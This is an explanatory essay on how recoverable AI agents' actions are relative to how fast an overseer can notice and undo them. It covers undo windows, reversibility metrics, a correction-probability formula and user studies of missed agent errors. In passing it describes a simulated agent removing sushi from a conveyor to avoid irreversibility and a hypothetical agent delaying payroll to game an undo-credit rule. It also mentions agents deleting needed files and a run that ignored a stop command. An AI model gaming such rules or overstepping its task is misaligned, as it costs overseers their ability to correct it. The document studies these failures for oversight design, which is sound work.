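# Recoverability relative to what the overseer can perceive and how fast they can react

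## What it takes for a person to undo an agent's action in time

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on a person's behalf over several steps, such as deleting files, sending messages, buying things or editing documents. Researchers disagree about which systems qualify. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses a practical test of whether the system has tools it can use to act, such as running code or calling other programs. The overseer is the person responsible for noticing and correcting the agent's mistakes. With consumer products, this is usually the ordinary user, who has no training for the job and is often busy with something else.

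An undo path is a means of reversing an action's effect, such as a recycle bin, a backup or a cancel button. Most undo paths expire, and the time from the action until that happens is the correction window. Its length varies widely. For an email, Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* lists cancellation periods of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds. After that, the sender can't recall the message, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. For a deleted file on a Windows computer, the University of Hawaii's *Auto-Deleting Files in Recycle Bin* gives settings for when the file is automatically removed, which include 1 day, 14 days, 30 days and never. To recover from an agent's mistake, a person must find out about it, understand it and complete the undo before the window closes.

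### Between two moments of attention

An agent can take many actions between a person's instruction and the next time that person looks. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counted these actions in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100, as the agent read files, edited code and ran commands. Experts' instructions led to about twelve actions, and novices' to about five. A second Anthropic analysis found that the agent worked for a median of around 45 seconds at a time, though by January 2026 the longest one in a thousand of these stretches lasted more than 45 minutes. Both analyses cover interactive sessions, in which a person is at least nominally present. Agents that run on a schedule or overnight can go much longer without anyone looking.

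How long an agent works between points of human involvement is largely a design choice. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 documented incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* and concluded that what a person can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how much the agent completes between those points. Whoever deploys the agent sets that amount, so the same model doing the same task can leave one user time to step in and another none.

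Even a prompt and attentive user needs a way to undo what the agent did. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can rewind its direct edits to files but not changes it makes by running shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. Both kinds of change might occur in the same stretch of work, and a user who relies on rewinding might not discover the gap until they need to undo something. Recovery also gets little attention in the research literature. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents' persistent memory and state, found some rollback mechanism in 27 of the 435 works it covers. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found that 40 clearly described tool use and 2 clearly described recovery. Their count covers only public material, so some products may have recovery features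 that nobody has written up.

### The six steps of correction time

Correction time is the time from the agent's action to the completed undo. It has six steps: a signal reaches the person, who notices it, understands it, decides what to do, and reaches the control, and then the undo takes effect.

The division follows research on warnings. *Preface to the Special Issue*, by Mayhorn and Wogalter, summarises a standard model in which a warning travels from a source through a channel to a receiver, then must get through attention, comprehension, beliefs and motivation to change the receiver's behaviour. A block at any stage can end the process. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, the computer scientist Lorrie Cranor adapted the model to computer security. She added the person's capabilities, because security systems sometimes require things that people cannot do, and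 interference, because technology fails and attackers tamper with messages. Cranor offers the framework as a checklist and cautions that people may skip or repeat stages, so adding up the stages' durations is a simplification, though a useful one when the undo path has an expiry time.

Delivering the alert can take the longest. A phone may be off, a filter may divert an email, or street noise may drown out a chime. Often there is no alert, because the agent has no indication that it made a mistake. The overseer then finds out only by coming across the damage. Some errors, such as wrong code that passes its tests, are silent failures that leave no visible sign.

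An overseer can also fail to notice a signal that arrives. Cranor points to habituation, in which people stop registering a stimulus they see often, and to competition from whatever task the person is doing. Passive signals, such as a changed icon, are the most likely to be missed. In an eye-tracking study that Cranor cites, most people visiting encrypted websites never tried to look for the padlock symbol. Detection latency is the time from the action until the overseer notices that something is wrong. Some people never notice some errors, and the never-notice probability is the chance of that happening.

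A person who notices that something is wrong still needs time to work out what happened, for example that the agent deleted a folder and that the folder is still in the bin. Agents typically leave a log of their steps, but it may be long. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked an agent's work. With a verbose display, participants missed small but consequential errors. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully affect their accuracy. So if people finish this step faster, that is only weak evidence that more of them will get the right answer.

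A person can decide instantly or wait for a colleague's opinion. People hesitate when they have seen many false alarms, doubt that the remedy will work, or resent the interruption. Hesitation is sometimes sensible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) point out in *Can You Undo It?* that restoring an old copy of a file can erase work that a colleague has added since.

The person also has to reach the control that undoes the action. It may be on another device, behind a forgotten password, or in a menu that the person cannot find. Restoring a deleted file may require an administrator who is on holiday. Screen reader software presents the screen as speech or braille, one item after another, so a blind person using it may have to move through many items to reach a button that a sighted user clicks within a second.

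Even after a person presses the button, a large backup can take hours to restore, and a command to stop may fail to reach a running agent, as happened to one user in the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected. People also need a way to tell whether the undo worked. Otherwise, they may press the button again or assume that a failed restoration succeeded.

### A deleted folder, from Friday to Monday

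In a hypothetical case, the owner of a small design firm asks an agent to free up space on the firm's storage drive, then leaves for the weekend. At 21:00 on Friday, the agent deletes a folder of old client drawings that the owner still needs. The folder goes into a recycle bin that empties after 24 hours. No alert goes out, because the agent has done roughly what the owner asked.

The owner opens the drive at 9:00 on Monday, looks for the drawings at 9:20, and finds them missing. Reading the agent's log takes ten minutes, deciding to restore the folder takes one, and finding the bin takes four, but the bin emptied at 21:00 on Saturday. Restoring the folder would have taken another five minutes, for a correction time of 60 hours and 40 minutes from the deletion.

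Throughout Friday night and most of Saturday, the deletion was reversible by any reasonable description of the software. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts a side effect as reversible if the system running the agent holds a recent snapshot and can restore the earlier state without outside help. The bin served as that snapshot. Waghmare and Sufi set stricter conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, existing authority to write it back, and no outside party who has already seen or acted on the change. The deletion met those too for 24 hours, but the owner was away for 60. The system could have undone the deletion in time but the owner could not, and nothing about the deletion itself would have revealed this. Statistics on how often agents take irreversible actions have the same problem. Anthropic had its Claude model classify nearly a million individual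 tool calls, and 0.8% of them appeared irreversible. A classifier that looks at one call in isolation would probably put a deletion into a 24-hour bin among the other 99.2%, however long the owner was away.

The outcome depends on small changes to the circumstances.

| What changes | Correction window | Correction time | The folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 h | 60 h 40 min | Lost |
| The bin keeps items for two days | 48 h | 60 h 40 min | Lost |
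| The bin keeps items for three days | 72 h | 60 h 40 min | Recovered |
| Three days, but Monday is a holiday | 72 h | 84 h 40 min | Lost |
| A phone alert names the folder; the owner reads it at 22:30 and restores the folder from the phone | 24 h | 1 h 45 min | Recovered |
| Same alert, but the bin opens only from the office | 24 h | About 60 h | Lost |
| The alert is a chime that the owner cannot hear, with a message that vanishes | 24 h | 60 h 40 min | Lost |
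| Same chime, but the message stays until the owner finds it at 8:00 on Saturday | 24 h | About 11 h | Recovered |

Doubling the retention period would not save the folder here, but one day more than that would, unless a public holiday lengthens the weekend. The end of the window is less definite than the table suggests. On managed Windows computers, administrators can set how long files stay in the bin, from 0 to 365 days, but the clean-up may run daily, weekly, monthly or, by default, only when disk space is low, so a file can remain past its limit. The window can also close early. Personal accounts on OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service, keep deleted items for 30 days, but Microsoft says the oldest items are removed first when the bin is full. An agent that kept deleting large files all weekend could fill the bin and cause Friday's folder to be removed well before Monday.

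The owner learns of the mistake from the phone alert within 90 minutes, but how useful that is depends on where the restore button is. The alert's wording also matters, because if it had read "Storage clean-up complete", the owner would have thought nothing was wrong.

The owner may miss the chime because they are deaf or because the phone is on silent in a coat pocket. A blind owner might hear the chime but miss the message if the screen reader never announced it. In each case, the system's records would show an alert at 21:01. A designer who used those records to measure delivery time would get one minute, although the alert took 60 hours to reach this owner.

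### Approval, hold and undo

The designer could also have chosen a different safeguard for Friday night. Approval, delay and undo differ in what happens when the overseer does nothing, though people commonly talk about them as stronger and weaker versions of the same safeguard.

When approval is required, the agent asks before it acts and does nothing if no one answers. The drawings would have survived the weekend, but the drive would have stayed full. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, warns that approval steps without a timeout or a fallback can stall an agent indefinitely when the reviewer is unavailable. Shi and DiFranzo expect constant approval requests to produce fatigue and superficial consent, and users do seem to tire of them in practice. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code approved every action automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions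 did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They had moved from giving permission to watching and stepping in, so they depend more on noticing errors quickly.

A hold delays the action, then lets it proceed unless somebody cancels. Gmail's cancellation period is an everyday example. The action has no effect on the outside world during the hold, which makes holds valuable for actions that can't really be undone, such as sending an email. A 30-second hold on Friday night would not have helped the owner, but a hold until Monday noon would have, though it would have meant a weekend without the extra disk space.

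With undo, the action takes effect at once and can be reversed for a limited time. Here too, the action stands if nobody responds, and in the meantime colleagues keep working from the altered file and other programs pick up the change. Undo interrupts people least, so it is attractive for routine work. Under the guidance from AWS, agents can carry out low-risk, reversible actions on their own, operators are kept aware of medium-risk actions, and high-risk or irreversible actions need explicit approval. An agent following such a scheme could well delete the drawings without asking, because the bin makes the deletion look reversible.

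Someone has to choose how long a hold lasts and how long an action can be undone. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025), a catalogue of design options for software that analyses data together with people, lists both fixed delays and delays that the agent calculates from some metric. In principle, that metric could be the time a particular overseer needs. Ordinary products instead offer preset lengths, such as 5 to 30 seconds for an email or 1 to 30 days for a file, and these options are the same whether the user is at the screen or away for days.

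Shi and DiFranzo propose asking, for any consequential action, what people can undo, "by whom, and within what time". Answering that properly requires knowing two things that a list of features doesn't include: how long real people take to get from an agent's error to a completed undo, and whether an agent can estimate that time for its own overseer before it acts. A correction window is usable if it is long enough for a stated share of real overseers to complete the undo. The definition must include a share because some people will never notice the error, however long the window stays open.

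## Definitions of reversibility, and a definition that includes the overseer

Researchers defined reversible actions years before language models could send email. They wanted robots and simulated agents to practise tasks without causing damage the machines couldn't undo, so they measured what the machine itself could restore. More recent definitions, written for agents that use software tools, also account for backups and permissions. They still leave out how long a person takes to notice a mistake, but a short formula can add it.

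### What the agent can put back

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error, and each trial needs a starting arrangement. A simulator can restart at once, but a robot that has pushed an object off the table has to wait for somebody to pick it up. To reduce that waiting, *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two behaviours together, one that attempts the task and one that resets the scene afterwards. Before each step, the algorithm estimates how well the reset behaviour could recover from it. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the agent skips the step and starts resetting. In the simplest case, where a reset either succeeds or fails, the estimate is the probability of success.

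In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without adding steps to the solution. In a simulated pushing task, the method learned somewhat more slowly than ordinary training but eventually matched it with half as many manual resets. The algorithm treats a state as irreversible once the reset behaviour has failed a set number of times, so the label depends on the agent's current skill. People's only role in the method is to perform manual resets.

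Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted an agent to avoid needless damage without a list of everything it must not damage. They start from how easily the agent can get from one state of the world, x, to another, y:

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N]

Here π is a way of behaving, N is the number of steps the agent takes to reach y when it behaves that way, and γ is a discount of at most 1 that makes slow journeys count for less. With γ = 1, R is simply the best achievable chance of ever getting there. The penalty then compares the current state s with a baseline s′, the state that would have come about if the agent had done nothing:

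d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every possible state x, and |S| is the number of states, so d is the average loss of reachability. The agent's reward falls by d times a constant that sets how much side effects matter.

Suppose a room has ten places to stand and two vases, each either intact or broken. That makes 40 states, and the agent can reach all of them while both vases are intact. Breaking one vase puts 20 states out of reach, so with γ = 1 the penalty is 0.5. Breaking both puts 30 out of reach and raises the penalty to 0.75. An older measure, which depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so under that measure an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other.

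The choice of baseline matters too. When Krakovna and colleagues compared the world with its starting state, their simulated agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry person could eat it, because eating is irreversible. Comparing each step with doing nothing at that step removed this incentive to interfere. All of these experiments used very simple grid worlds, and the researchers present them as a proof of concept.

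Relative reachability measures which states the agent could reach if it acted as well as possible, counting time in the agent's own steps. On Saturday morning, the design firm's agent could have restored the deleted drawings in a step or two, but it had no reason to, because only the owner knew they still mattered. The full version of the measure also accounts for what would happen if the agent did nothing more, so it would count the drawings as lost when the bin emptied on Saturday night. But it would count the same loss for an owner who checked the drive every evening and would have caught the mistake.

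### What the tools and permissions allow

Agents built on language models mostly act through software tools. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts these actions into four classes by whether and how they can be undone. An idempotent action, such as reading a file, leaves the outside world unchanged. A reversible action has an exact inverse. For example, deleting a file undoes its creation. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a follow-up action, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee, can produce an acceptable result. An irreversible action has no remedy, or only one at a prohibitive cost.

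One algorithm handles cases where users change their minds while an agent is working. When a revision arrives, the algorithm finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with it, goes back to just before that action and replans from there. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, it did about as well as starting over and discarded 14.6 times fewer completed steps.

Zhai and colleagues summarise a task by its reversibility ratio, the share of its available tools that are idempotent or reversible. They argue that in a run of n actions, at least (1 − ratio) × n will on average carry an unavoidable cost. That follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. If one of an agent's ten tools is irreversible, the agent might call it at every step or never.

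This theory treats the user's revision as an event at an unpredictable time t. Yet how much work is lost depends largely on t, because the agent may have to discard every step it took between the conflict and the revision. With the same tools and the same ratio, a user who notices the problem after three steps loses less work than one who notices after thirty.

Waghmare and Sufi come closer to including the overseer in their definition. They sort each action into one of five classes for a particular principal, meaning the actor whose existing authority and recovery tools are available.

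| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step at a bounded cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask every time |
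| R4, irreversible | No remedy exists | Never act without authorisation |

The three conditions for exact restoration cover the record, the authority and whether outsiders have seen the change, but none requires a person to notice the change in time. The policy for restorable actions ends with a notification, which satisfies the policy even if nobody reads it. A tool's entry can include an optional undo window, and anyone who classes an action as restorable because a backup exists must declare how long they will keep the backup. The scheme can therefore record the correction window, but it has no field for how long the overseer needs.

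Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside software. Their draft registry has 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. More than half of the tools that change anything are in R4, the irreversible class.

The labels are less settled than those counts suggest. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and 75 of the 148 completed ratings matched the registry. Of the 31 tools labelled "restorable", one kept its label, 15 moved to "compensable", 10 to "hard to recover" and 5 to "irreversible". A single reviewer who is also an author can't establish which labels are right. But the disagreement matters for R1, where the agent changes something first and tells people afterwards. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions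 about who could carry out the recovery.

### How delay damages an undo

An undo can erase later work even while it is still available. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by letting an agent's edit go through, then adding a second person's edit before trying to recover. Restoring the whole saved file erased the second person's work in all eight cases. Restoring it only if nobody had touched the file since preserved that work in all eight, but left the agent's edit in place. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with the agent's version and the current one, removed the agent's edit and kept the later work when the two were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the merge stopped without changing anything.

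In Git, the system that most programmers use to track versions of their code, an attempt to undo an agent's change removed someone else's instead. The agent had recorded its change, and a contributor had then recorded another. Before the contributor's change, the usual command for going back one step would have undone the agent's. Afterwards, it removed the contributor's change from the latest version of the history and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file was still on disk, so the work wasn't lost, but somebody would have had to realise what had happened.

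In a database test, the agent created a table and someone added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly how it looked before the agent acted, but also deleted that row. A check that compared only the starting and final states would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

The researchers chose these scenarios to expose weaknesses and used small artificial files, so the results don't show how often a late undo destroys work in a real office. But the mechanism should apply wherever several people share a file. Suppose colleagues make five edits an hour, and repairing the agent's mistake by hand takes as much work as ten edits. Restoring the old file is worthwhile for the first two hours. After that, it erases more work than it saves, even if the product keeps old versions for 30 days.

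Some actions can be undone only until a certain event occurs. In the Chromium and Firefox versions that Waghmare and Sufi tested, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but not after a browser restart. One database tool in their tests made each update permanent before reporting back, so the ordinary rollback command could not undo it.

*Revoco*, an open-source program for undoing agents' actions, includes rules for similar cases in business software. A change to someone's pay or position in Workday, a personnel system, is reversible until payroll runs. An accounting document in SAP, which large companies use for their finances, is reversible while its accounting period is open. The same command deletes an object from Amazon's storage service whether or not the customer has turned on versioning, but the object is recoverable only if they have.

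The program also reports how long remains until the first undo option expires. In its example, 4 minutes remain and three of five actions are still recoverable. This is useful because incident teams usually measure how long recovery took, which they learn only afterwards. Whether 4 minutes is enough depends on what the overseer can perceive and how fast they can react.

### What model guidelines and the law ask for

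Some AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and several mention reversibility or stopping. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models, lists considerations for weighing a possible harm. These include its likelihood, the number of people affected and its severity, "including how reversible or irreversible it is". The list has no separate entry for how long the affected person would need to discover the harm and respond. The nearest entry is vulnerability, which calls for more care in consumer products. Askell and colleagues also want Claude not to undermine authorised people who act as a check on it, for example when they tell it to stop an action, which they can do only if they know about the action.

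In the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI asks for extra care with tool calls that are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Treating deletion as hard to reverse is a sensible default, but it considers only the type of action, and a deleted file may be gone immediately or may sit in a bin for a month. The same document includes the example of an assistant that is asked to clean up a desktop and deletes all the files, which resembles what happened to the design firm. A companion page, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, describes agents as filling in details on their own while "carefully controlling real-world side effects".

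OpenAI released a new version of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes five underlying values and the company's desire for models to use good judgment while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version line by line with its predecessor and judged the two similar in philosophy and in practice. The new version adds a principle of cooperating when people monitor, correct or stop the model, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). Cooperating with a correction is valuable, but a model can do so only after someone has issued the correction.

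Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers systems classed as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to override or reverse a system's output and to halt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure. The article sets no time limit for these actions, but a regulator could still argue that oversight isn't effective if nobody can reach the stop button before the damage is done. An assistant that tidies a small firm's storage drive would probably not count as high-risk.

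### Adding the person

The rule that Eysenbach and colleagues gave their robots blocks a step unless the chance of a successful reset is high enough. An overseer-relative version can keep the threshold and replace the agent's chance of resetting the scene with the overseer's chance of undoing the step.

Let W be the correction window, T the correction time and q the never-notice probability. The chance that the overseer corrects the mistake is

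P(corrected) = (1 − q) × P(T ≤ W)

The first factor is the chance that the person notices. The second is the chance that, having noticed, they complete every step and the undo takes effect before the window closes. T describes only people who notice, because otherwise the formula would count failures to notice twice. An action is recoverable at the 90% level, for example, if the product of the two factors is at least 0.9 for the overseer in question. The same formula works for a hold if W is the length of the hold and T ends when the cancellation takes effect.

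To see how it behaves, assume that correction times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 60 seconds and a spread (sigma) of 1. This shape is common for human response times, where most people are fairly quick and a few are much slower. Half of the people who notice then finish within a minute, and about two thirds take between 22 and 163 seconds. These values are illustrative, and real ones would have to come from experiments on people supervising agents.

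Among overseers who notice, the share who finish within W seconds is Φ(ln(W/60)/sigma), where Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x. With sigma = 1, the share is about 24% for a 30-second window, where ln(30/60) is −0.69, and about 95% for a 300-second window, where ln(300/60) is 1.61.

| Correction window | Everyone notices (q = 0) | One in five never notices (q = 0.2) |
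|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 30 seconds | 24% | 20% |
| 1 minute | 50% | 40% |
| 5 minutes | 95% | 76% |
| 1 hour | Over 99.9% | 80% |

Gmail's longest cancellation period, 30 seconds, would save about a quarter of these overseers, even if all of them eventually noticed the mistake. A five-minute window would save far more. If one person in five never notices, extending the window from five minutes to an hour adds only four percentage points, and no extension can save more than 80% of them.

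The formula also shows how long the window must last for a chosen share of overseers to succeed. For 90%, that is about 3.6 minutes if everyone notices and about 5 minutes if 5% never do. If 10% never do, no window is long enough, because all of the remaining 90% would have to finish in time and some will always take longer. A small error in q can therefore matter more than a large error in the median.

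Average times are also a poor guide. The slow tail pulls the mean up to 99 seconds, but a window of that length is too short for 31% of the people who notice. If the spread is wider, with a sigma of 1.5 and the same median, success within five minutes falls from 95% to 86%, while success within 30 seconds rises from 24% to 32%, because there are more very fast people as well as more very slow ones.

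A single smooth curve can't describe an overseer who is sometimes at the screen and sometimes away for the weekend. If the overseer is away 30% of the time and has about a 95% chance of success within five minutes when present, the overall chance is about 66%. An agent that knew whether its overseer was at the screen could use 95% or nearly zero instead, which would be much more useful than an average that is wrong in both situations.

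Two refinements follow from the recovery tests. First, W should sometimes end before the official expiry, at the point where restoring the old state would destroy more than it saves. Second, W may be uncertain and related to T, because an agent is most likely to fill the bin, and so close the window early, when nobody is watching. Multiplying an average window by an average response time, or treating the two as independent, would then make recovery look more likely than it is.

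### An agent that doesn't wait

The formula so far covers a single action. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions may repeat the mistake until somebody stops it, for example by sending the wrong attachment to one client after another. If it acts λ times a minute and T is now the number of minutes until it has stopped, it makes λ × T mistakes. At six messages a minute, an overseer who takes the median 60 seconds lets six messages through. The average over all overseers who notice is about ten, because some take much longer than the median. Halving the agent's speed reduces this total as much as halving the overseer's time.

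If the overseer never notices, the agent carries on until it finishes. For a run of H minutes that is much longer than a typical T, the expected number of wrong messages is

λ × [(1 − q) × mean T + q × H]

With q = 0.2 and a one-hour run, the total is about 80 messages, nine tenths of them from cases where nobody notices. If every overseer who notices were twice as fast, the total would fall only to about 76, whereas halving the share who never notice would reduce it to about 45.

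When errors can be undone only for a limited time, the number that become permanent depends on both the length of that undo window and how quickly the overseer responds. Suppose that the agent is editing records and makes six errors a minute, and that each edit can be undone for 30 seconds. An overseer who stops the agent after one minute and reverses everything still reversible is left with three permanent errors out of six. One who takes three minutes is left with 15 out of 18, so taking three times as long leaves five times as many permanent errors. In general, if λ is the error rate, T is the time until the overseer stops the agent and W is the undo window, the number of permanent errors is λ × (T − W) whenever T is longer than W.

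Both calculations assume that each action does equal harm. But an agent that deletes files eventually has none left to delete, while wrong invoices may do increasing damage as clients start to pay them. Stopping the agent late can also lose good work, because the rollback rule from Zhai and colleagues discards any correct steps the agent built on top of its first mistake.

### Objections to a definition that depends on the person

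Under this definition, the same deletion can be recoverable for a designer at her desk and unrecoverable for her colleague on a flight. This makes it awkward to give a tool a single label, as Waghmare and Sufi's registry does. An auditor would also have to establish who was supposed to be watching before deciding whether an agent had followed a rule about reversible actions.

Existing definitions, however, already depend on a particular agent or person. Relative reachability depends on what the agent can do. The R classes depend on the principal's authority, so the same deletion might be restorable for an employee who can open the bin and hard to recover for one who has to ask an administrator. A registry could also keep publishing the facts that are the same for everyone, such as the length of the window and the location of the undo control. The deployer would combine these facts with T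 and q for its own overseers.

A more serious problem is that an average over many people can hide a group who can never undo anything. Suppose a product's undo message reaches 95 users in 100, all of whom respond in time. The other five use screen readers that never announce it. The product achieves 95% overall, but for those five q is 1 and every action is final. A longer window would not help them. So the target has to hold separately for groups who receive the signal in different ways, and preferably for each person over many occasions.

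Another objection is that the definition rewards inattention. If a rule requires a 90% chance of correction, an agent whose overseer ignores alerts has to hold its actions longer and so works more slowly. The longer holds also delay colleagues who depend on the work, and they give the overseer even less reason to pay attention. A firm might reasonably prefer to replace the overseer.

Under the formula, no hold reaches 90% when q is 0.2, so there is no case for slowing the agent indefinitely. The firm would do better with a more noticeable alert, a second overseer or approval in advance, although an inattentive overseer may approve without reading. Other remedies don't slow the agent. The firm can keep deleted files longer, which takes storage space, or leave irreversible steps until late in a task, as Zhai and colleagues suggest, so that everything before them can proceed at full speed.

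An agent could also exploit the rule. If it earned credit for every undo path that stayed open, it might delay a payroll run to keep a personnel change reversible, much as the simulated agent in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments took the sushi off the belt. Their remedy should also work here. The rule would compare the overseer's chance of correcting the outcome after the agent's action with the chance if the agent had done nothing, and hold the agent responsible only for the difference.

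The complaint about inattention is still partly valid, because T doesn't show why a person is slow. A blind user may need three minutes because the undo button comes last on the page, even though she started looking for it immediately. Giving her a slower agent would put her at a disadvantage because of a badly designed page. Designers can distinguish inattention from bad design only if they measure the time a person takes to notice a problem separately from the time they take to reach the control, and in her case they should move the button.

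## Experiments on people supervising AI agents

None of the experiments covered here measured correction time in full, though doing so is easy in principle. An agent would make a mistake at a known moment, the overseer would have to find it without help, and timing would stop once the undo had taken effect. Some experiments started timing when the interface asked the person to check, others when the task began, and none ended with an undo that could expire. They did cover parts of the process, such as where people look while an agent works, whether they notice its errors and how long they take to step in. They provide more evidence about the probability that an overseer never notices an error than about speed.

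### Where people look while an agent works

An agent often takes a minute or two to carry out an instruction, which is a long time to watch a log but too short to get much else done. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 daily users about these waits. Ten often watched to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But most found the running log hard to follow, and one regularly missed the end of a run despite watching for it. Eleven sometimes switched to other work, and seven turned to their phones or social media.

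The researchers then built Sidecar, a chat that sits next to the agent's own. It lists decisions the agent made without being told to, along with ideas to explore, and it cannot change the agent's work. Sixteen people at a large technology company each did two tasks, one with Sidecar and one without. Half built small web tools and the other half generated videos. The researchers encouraged them to behave as they normally would while waiting.

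The median wait was 76 seconds without Sidecar and 72 seconds with it. Participants spent 35% of their waiting time in other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. They left the agent's tab in 26 of 56 waits without Sidecar and in 7 of 63 with it.

If an undo message had appeared at a random moment in one of the ordinary waits and vanished a few seconds later, there is roughly a 35% chance that the person would have had another tab open. The real chance of missing the message is probably higher, because a log records which tab is open but not whether anyone is looking at it. One participant kept the agent on screen while using a phone. The 35% also excludes time spent in programs other than the browser.

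With Sidecar, six participants discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was working. One of them said that without it, they first understood what the agent was doing when they saw the interface it had built. Pu and colleagues did not time these discoveries, but the typical wait was just over a minute, so noticing a decision before the end of the run would usually save about a minute at most. That could be enough time to stop an email that is held for 30 seconds before sending, but it makes almost no difference to recovering a file that stays in a bin for 30 days.

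Sidecar raised the median rating of mental demand during the waits from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale, although participants also felt that their attention was less fragmented. Many watched the side chat instead of the agent's code, so they may have been less likely to see an error that Sidecar failed to list. Five participants mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest, and a single session can't show whether people would still read the list after a month.

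### Errors that people never notice

Being at the screen is often not enough to catch an agent's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six short programming tasks, split into two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code that visibly failed the supplied checks for another, and code with a silent defect for the third. The silently defective code passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, and they could read the code, run their own examples, question the agent or edit the file before handing in their work.

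In one task, the program had to total each gym member's charges and refunds. The defective version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and then an equal refund would have seen the error, because the balance would not have been zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code might not have revealed it.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In most of the other cases, participants did some checking, but it failed at different points.

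| How far the participant got | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Tested something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants found and fixed two more defects by other routes. So they noticed 32 of the 71 defects and missed 39 (55%). In five of the misses, the participant misread evidence that was on the screen. In four other cases, participants recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

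These results are more informative about q, the probability that someone never notices a defect, than about detection latency. Participants who missed a defect handed in the code and moved on to the next task, so they have no detection time. With q at 0.55, the chance of correction in the formula is at most 45%. Four participants noticed the defect but failed to repair it, which lowers the actual success rate to 39%. In the formula, their correction time is infinite.

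Participants in the study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The 10.8 minutes cover the whole task, including the repair, so they don't show when participants noticed the defect. The reason for the difference is also unclear, because people who look for longer may find more defects, but finding one also creates more work.

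Comparing tasks suggests that time alone did not help much. In a timetable task, the agent's code wrongly merged classes that ran back to back. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on this task, and 1 of 12 caught the defect. They spent 6.1 minutes on the refund task, and 9 of 12 caught the defect there. Detection depended heavily on whether the participant thought of the right test, so a single value of q for coding agents would not be very useful.

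Outside the laboratory, someone can still discover a missed defect later. A gym member might complain about a missing refund after several weeks, and the gym could then restore the old code if it had kept a copy, but it may already have sent out many wrong bills. The 55% is the chance of not noticing the defect before handing in the work, so the chance of never noticing it is probably lower.

Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents were no better at catching the agent's mistakes.

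### Confidence and other signs of a missed error

In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases, participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, so if an agent had asked whether they were sure, they would have said yes in most of the failures. Average confidence was 4.1 for the timetable task and 4.5 for the refund task, although the number of people who caught the defect differed greatly between the two.

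Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, averaging 4.1 for resolved defects and 3.5 for unresolved ones. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and ten of them gave themselves a higher rating for the one they caught. But people used the scale differently, so a new rating would be useful to an agent only when compared with that person's usual rating.

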